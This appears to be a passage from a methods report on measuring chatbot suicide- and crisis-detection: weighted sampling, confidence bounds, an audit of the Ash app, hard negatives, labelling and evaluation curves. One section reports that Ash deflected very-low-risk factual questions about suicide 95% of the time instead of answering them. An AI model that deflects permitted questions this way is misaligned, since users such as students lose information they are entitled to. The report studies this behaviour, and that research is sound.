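| *Between Help and Harm*, replies | 60.2% | Lower grades on non-crises if the judge counts the habit as overreacting |
| OpenAI's test for prohibited content | Share not stated in the scores | Little or none |
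| Anthropic's test of harmless requests | All | None, because the chatbot still answers |

*DistressBench* and OpenAI's difficult cases can support the claim that a chatbot usually responds well when a user is clearly in danger. VERA-MH can add evidence that the chatbot asks about suicide when it should. None of them can show that the chatbot avoids treating ordinary sadness as a crisis, and a company could improve its scores on some of them by making its chatbot more alarmist.

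*Between Help and Harm* offers some support for the claim that chatbots avoid unneeded crisis responses, but only in replies to single messages, and the chatbots it tested are more than a year old. It does not report separate results for mourners, people venting about work or writers of fiction. A developer could start by having clinicians relabel its 1,231 non-crisis messages, sort them into such groups, and count how many receive an unneeded crisis response.

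## Building a test set with realistic prevalence

Relabelled benchmark messages would show how a detector treats people who are sad, but not how many false alarms and misses it produces in a particular product. To measure those, a company has to label a sample of its own traffic. Crises are so rare that a simple random sample is very inefficient. At a prevalence of 0.05%, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT messages, clinicians would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 real cases. At one minute per message, that would take more than 3,300 hours.

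Even 100 real cases give only a rough measure of sensitivity. If the detector flags 80 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of labels needed for a given margin of error is inversely proportional to prevalence. For a 95% interval, the formula is:

labels = 3.84 × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (margin² × prevalence)

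Clinicians would need about 25,000 labels to measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 points if prevalence were 1%, and almost 500,000 if it were 0.05%. The equivalent formula for accuracy does not include prevalence, so measuring accuracy takes few labels, but accuracy is close to useless for events this rare.

### Weighted sampling

The developer can address this by labeling more of the messages that are likely to matter. This involves dividing messages into groups, usually by the detector's score, and sampling some groups more heavily than others. The developer records each message's chance of selection and weights its label by one divided by that chance. If clinicians read one in five flagged messages, each real crisis they find counts as five. The weights correct for the uneven sampling, so the totals still describe the full traffic.

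Suppose a detector reads 1,000,000 messages and flags 5,000. Clinicians review 1,000 of the flagged messages, chosen at random, and find 200 real crises. This implies about 1,000 of the 5,000 flags are right, a precision of 20%. The clinicians also review 5,000 of the 995,000 unflagged messages and find no crises, so the detector seems to have a sensitivity of 100%.

The rule of three shows how wrong that could be. If none of *n* randomly chosen cases has a certain property, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 5,000 messages the limit is 0.06%, so the 995,000 messages could include about 600 missed crises. The detector may therefore have caught only 1,000 of 1,600 crises, a sensitivity of 63%.

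*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula behind the rule. If a share *r* of messages are crises, the chance that *n* random messages include none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *r* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large samples this is very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug companies use the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If 300 of the 5,000 unflagged messages came from teenagers, the limit for teenagers alone would be 1%, which is far too high to be reassuring. The same paper warns that the rule can make unseen side effects look more common than they are, and the 600 misses are likewise an upper limit rather than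 an estimate.

A detector's misses often have scores just below the threshold, so clinicians can find more of them by sampling heavily there. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged messages fall into that band, and clinicians review 2,000 of them as well as 5,000 of the rest:

| Group | Messages | Reviewed | Crises found | Each stands for | Estimated crises |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
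| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| All other messages | 975,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 195 | 0 |

The detector now appears to have caught 1,000 of 1,200 crises, or 83%. The original 5,000 unflagged messages would on average have included only one of the 200 misses, with a 37% chance of including none.

Sampling near the threshold cannot rule out misses among messages with very low scores. By the rule of three, the last group could still contain as many as 585 crises, which would lower sensitivity to 56%. Finding even one crisis in that group's sample would add 195 misses to the estimate and reduce estimated sensitivity from 83% to 72%.

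Companies already use weighted sampling to measure other rare content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has used it every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and with its score from the company's risk models. Weighting can't correct for posts that could never have been chosen, so a small constant keeps every post's chance above zero, and new posts without a score get the day's median score. Using risk scores as well as views made rule-breaking posts 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

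The scores are used only to choose which posts to label, so poor scores make Pinterest's estimates less precise but don't bias them. When the team updates the risk model, it draws samples with both versions and checks that the estimates agree. It also tracks the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 8,000 labels in the table above, that is about 5,250. The sample is therefore about as precise as 5,250 random messages for measuring anything unrelated to the detector's score, such as average message length. It is much more precise than 8,000 random messages for measuring crises, because they mostly have high scores.

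Pinterest has an LLM label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each type of violation, and people check a random sample of its labels. The developer of a crisis detector should be more careful about relying on LLM labels. If an LLM wrongly labelled one ordinary message in 1,000 as a crisis, at a prevalence of 0.05% it would produce about two false crisis labels for every real crisis. Dobi and colleagues point out that a bigger sample does not help when the problem is the quality of the labels.

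The benefit of weighting depends on how well the scores predict errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, compared several sampling methods on six datasets, none of them about distress. On a set of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen with both groups and score-based weights measured the error rate as accurately as about 900 random ones. On a breast cancer dataset with less useful scores, weighting by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding groups made it better than random. A developer who doesn't know how good the scores are should therefore use groups as well as weights.

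### The Ash audit

A second detector that makes different mistakes can search the low-scoring messages. Stamatis and colleagues used Ash's LLM judge this way to look for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They randomly sampled 20,000 sessions from users who had agreed to share their data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. They ran the judge four times on each session, and clinicians then reviewed the sessions that the judge had flagged but Ash's live safety classifier had not.

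| | September | December | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Positive runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | – |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as real | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier had missed all 80 confirmed sessions, but in 77 of them the chatbot, Ash, had given the user crisis resources. The other three all concerned self-harm, not suicide. One user had written an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a session. Another had promised Ash they would contact someone, but Ash gave no hotline. In the third session, Ash calmed the user down, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away. Ash didn't mention resources in that session, but it had given them a week earlier and gave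 them again three days later. Stamatis and colleagues counted all three as failures, but caution that a reply can be clinically appropriate without hotline text.

The 80 missed sessions are a minimum, because the audit could find a miss only if the judge flagged it. Clinicians did not review the 456 sessions that both systems flagged, so nobody knows how many were real cases. Even if all of them were, the classifier caught only about 85% of the real cases that the judge flagged. Reviewing 100 of those 456 sessions would have shown roughly how much lower the figure should be.

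The September batch also provides a check on sessions just below the stricter December threshold. Of the 576 flagged sessions, 318 had only one or two positive runs. None of these was a failure, so the December rule would still have found all three failures. Clinicians cannot have read all 318, since they reviewed only 276 September sessions. The classifier had caught the sessions they didn't review, and the audit counts its banner as a crisis resource.

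To look for cases that both systems had missed, clinicians read another 600 sessions, chosen at random from the 20,000, without seeing what either system had decided. Six sessions contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The judge, using the December threshold, flagged the six real cases and five others:

| Measure of the judge | Result | 95% interval |
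|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 6 of 6 (100%) | 54–100% |
| Specificity | 589 of 594 (99.2%) | 98.1–99.7% |
| Precision | 6 of 11 (55%) | 23–83% |

These figures describe the judge and not the live classifier, for which the audit gives no sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

Ash failed in none of the 600 sessions, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on its failure rate across all sessions. Only six sessions (1%) contained a real case, so a 0.5% failure rate could mean missing half of the people who needed help. Ash's success in all six is compatible with a true success rate of 54%.

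Stamatis and colleagues also offer a much lower estimate of 3 to 5.5 failures in 20,000 sessions. They get this range by dividing the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity, using first 100% and then 54%. This assumes that Ash failed at the same rate in the cases the judge missed as in those it caught. But a hint too vague for the judge to catch may also be too vague for Ash, so the true number could be higher.

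The audit is good evidence that the classifier alone misses many real cases and that the chatbot catches most of the cases the judge can recognise. It is weaker evidence about cases that are hard to recognise. Most of its authors work for Ash's maker, and outsiders cannot check the labels because the transcripts are private. Users who share their data may also differ from others in how distressed they are or how much they trust the app.

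Ash's users also differ from those of a general chatbot because they came to a mental-health app. If the judge had the same error rates in a product where 0.05% of conversations were real cases, its precision would fall from 6 in 11 to about 1 in 18.

### The unit and the random core

A developer building such a test set must first choose its unit, which should match the action the detector triggers. The unit should be a conversation if the detector shows a banner, and a user if it notifies a relative. To sample users, the developer can draw people at random and then draw conversations from each person, similar to what Dobi and colleagues suggest for counting the people who saw a harmful post. Drawing messages directly would over-represent people who write a lot.

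Exclusion rules can remove the users a test set most needs to include. The Ash audit left out sessions with fewer than three messages. This removes sessions opened by accident, but it also excludes anyone who wrote a single desperate message, read the reply and left.

The core of the test set should be a random sample of all conversations from a fixed period. The test set should also include flagged and near-threshold conversations sampled at higher rates, each stored with its chance of selection. Developers should not use the core to improve the detector, because once they have fixed the errors found there, the detector's error rates on the core will look better than those on new traffic. They should draw a new core every few months, since users and products change.

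If the core includes only people who agreed to share their data, the company can compare the detector's scores for those people with its scores for everyone else without anyone having to read a conversation. A large gap would mean the results from the core may not apply to other users.

### A separate set of hard negatives

A random core contains too few conversations involving grief or fiction to measure how the detector handles them. If one conversation in 200 concerns a bereavement, a core of 10,000 includes about 50. The developer therefore needs a separate set of hard negatives, conversations that resemble a crisis but are not one. This set needs separate groups for grief, venting, fiction, past crises and worry about someone else. Less obvious candidates include a cheerful "Byee" and a discussion of end-of-life care, which the Ash judge's instructions list among the things that can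 set off a detector by mistake.

The test set should also include factual questions about suicide. Stamatis and colleagues gave Ash and three versions of GPT-5 four questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. The GPT-5 models answered directly every time. Ash did so only 5% of the time, and otherwise turned to the user's safety or feelings or to sources of help. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge this could be sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance. A student writing a report would probably see it as avoidance, and a test of only crises would not reveal the problem.

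Developers should choose hard negatives by topic, not from the detector's past false alarms. The current detector fails all of those by definition, so almost any replacement would look like an improvement. Clinicians also need to confirm that each case is a negative, since some mourners are suicidal. Pairing negatives with closely matched crisis messages helps too, such as "I'll see him again one day" with "I'll be with him by Christmas". A detector that flags both messages, or neither, cannot tell them apart.

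Results from the hard negatives should stay separate from the core results. Suppose the detector raises 20 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary conversations in the core and wrongly flags 30 of the 200 mourners in the hard-negative set, or 15%. If 50 in every 10,000 conversations come from mourners, they receive seven or eight of the 20 false alarms. The core results alone would not show this. Adding the 200 mourners to a core of 10,000 would more than double the apparent false-alarm rate, because mourners would then make up a far larger share of the test set than of real traffic.

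### Labels and privacy

Several clinicians should label each conversation independently, after reading all of it and any earlier conversations that the detector can use. They should not know the detector's score, because a high score could make them look harder for signs of danger. Mixing flagged and unflagged conversations in one queue also helps prevent this.

A single wrong label among the low-scoring messages can greatly distort the estimate of missed crises. In the million-message example, one joke mislabelled as a crisis in the last group would add 195 nonexistent misses to the estimate. A second panel should therefore reread every apparent crisis in that group, along with some of the apparent non-crises so that corrections can go in both directions.

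Clinicians can disagree about a message without any of them making a mistake. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models*, a survey of AI in psychology, argue that disagreement between labels reflects real ambiguity and should not be removed as noise. They cite research from as early as 1954 in which trained clinicians disagreed about the same patient because of legitimate differences in interpretation. The developer should keep each clinician's label and include the cases where they disagree, because a test set of only unanimous cases would leave out the messages that are hardest to classify. If two of three clinicians think that the widow's message about being with Tom again shows suicidal thinking, it can count as two-thirds of a crisis. The developer can report sensitivity on unanimous cases separately.

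Deleting names does not always protect the writers. The widow's sister would recognise her from the two cups and the date of Tom's death, even if Tom's name were changed. Changing those details too protects her better but may alter what the message seems to mean. The Ash team used de-identified sessions from consenting users, obtained an exemption from a university ethics board, and did not publish the transcripts. Other companies could also keep their test sets private. They could still let independent clinicians relabel a sample on site, or they could run other developers' detectors on the set and publish the scores.

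De-identification also prevents reviewers from contacting someone who appears to be in danger. This matters little if the conversations are months old, but a company that labels last night's messages needs a way for reviewers to get help to the writer, and should tell users about it before they agree to share their data.

### Simulated users

Simulated users avoid the privacy problem, and a developer can create as many crises as the test needs. But the developer also chooses the prevalence, so simulated users cannot show how common crises are or how many false alarms real traffic would produce. They also tend to write differently from real people. Stamatis and colleagues cite research showing that even the best LLMs make simulated users too agreeable and unrealistic. A developer would be unlikely to invent anything like the Ash user's private code.

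Tests that researchers write themselves can also become too easy. Stamatis and colleagues ran four published safety tests on Ash and six general-purpose models. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests, which checked whether the models refused dangerous requests. Such tests can still detect when a new version has become much worse, but they cannot show which of two good systems is safer.

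Simulated users are most useful when real conversations are unavailable, as with a new product, or cannot answer the developers' question. For example, developers can test what happens when a user denies being suicidal and then mentions a plan, or when the widow's message contains a date, by creating two versions of a conversation that differ only in that detail. Simulated users can replace real ones in routine testing if several detectors have similar error rates on simulated and real conversations. The company would have to repeat that comparison after major changes, so it would still need some real conversations.

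### What to report

A published result should state the unit, the definition of a crisis and the number of cases that clinicians labelled. It should then give precision at the prevalence of the actual product, false alarms per 10,000 ordinary conversations, and sensitivity by level of risk, each with an interval. For the million-message example, the unit is a message. If 60 of the 200 crises found among the flags involved intent or a plan, as did 1 of the 20 found just below the threshold, the report would look like this:

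| Measure | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision, at a prevalence of about 0.12% | 20% | 18–23% |
| False alarms per 10,000 ordinary messages | 40 | 39–41 |
| Sensitivity, all crises | 83% | about 55–90% |
| Sensitivity, intent or a plan | 97% | about 33–100% |
| Sensitivity, suicidal thoughts only | 79% | about 47–86% |

The company would have a precise estimate of its false-alarm rate but a very uncertain estimate of its sensitivity. The range for intent or a plan is so wide because, under the rule of three, up to 585 such messages could be among the low scores. The detector probably wouldn't give hundreds of explicit plans a very low score, but the sample alone can't rule this out. Reporting the impressive 97% without the ranges would hide this uncertainty.

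A report should also give the prevalence beside the precision, so that readers can work out what the precision would be in other products. With the same error rates, the 20% precision would fall to about 9% in a product where 0.05% of messages are crises. A company with several products should report each one separately. In the finance study by Huang and colleagues, the combined share of false detections was 59%, which did not represent any of the three settings.

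### Precision–recall and ROC curves

A single threshold gives one pair of error rates. Developers who want to see how the detector performs at every threshold usually plot an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which shows sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. The AUC is the area under this curve. A precision–recall curve instead plots precision against sensitivity.

To see why the choice of graph matters, compare the invented detector from the Bayes calculations (A) with one that catches slightly fewer crises but raises far fewer false alarms (B):

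| | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision at 0.05% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector A | 95% | 1% | 4.5% |
| Detector B | 90% | 0.1% | 31% |

On a ROC graph, both detectors appear near the top left corner, where the best detectors are. Their false-alarm rates differ by less than one percentage point, which is barely visible on the graph, so A may even look better because its point is slightly higher. On a precision–recall graph they are far apart, because about one in three of B's flags is right, compared with one in 22 of A's.

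Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the precision–recall curve changes with prevalence, but the ROC curve does not. The precision–recall baseline also changes, because a classifier that guesses at random has a precision equal to the prevalence. A balanced test set would make the precision–recall curve look far too good, so the developer has to draw it from results weighted to match real prevalence.

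McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is a better way to compare models whenever positives are rare. They prove that AUPRC and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) weight ranking corrections differently. Suppose a real crisis ranks just below an ordinary message, and a developer corrects the order. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking this happens, while AUPRC rises more if both scores are high. They argue that if missing a positive is much worse than raising a false alarm, a measure should favour corrections among low scores. A company that chose its detector by AUPRC would therefore give little weight to improvements in recognising low-scoring, veiled crises like the message about the neighbour and the dog.

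The area under the precision–recall curve can also favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the scores for two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%. When they chose each adjustment by this measure, the ranking improved for the first group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it got worse for the second. When they chose by the area under the ROC curve, the ranking improved for both. On real data, the measure favoured the higher-prevalence group where prevalence differed widely between groups, but results were mixed where it was similar. If crises are more common among a chatbot's teenage users, a company that chooses its detector by this measure could end up with one that works better for teenagers and worse for adults.

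This objection applies to choosing between models by the area under the precision–recall curve, not to using the curve to show what share of flags would be right at a given threshold. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that every point on the ROC curve corresponds to a point on the precision–recall curve and vice versa, so the two contain the same information. A company can compare candidate detectors by their ROC curves in each group of users, then use a precision–recall curve at realistic prevalence to set the threshold.

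*Resolving power* also warns that a measured precision–recall curve is imprecise when samples are small and positives are very rare. With weighted samples, it is least precise at low thresholds. In the million-message example, the precision of the 5,000 flags is estimated from 200 confirmed crises, but the part of the curve where sensitivity approaches 100% depends on a group in which clinicians found no crises. The developer should draw the curve with uncertainty intervals and end it at the lowest-scoring labelled crisis.
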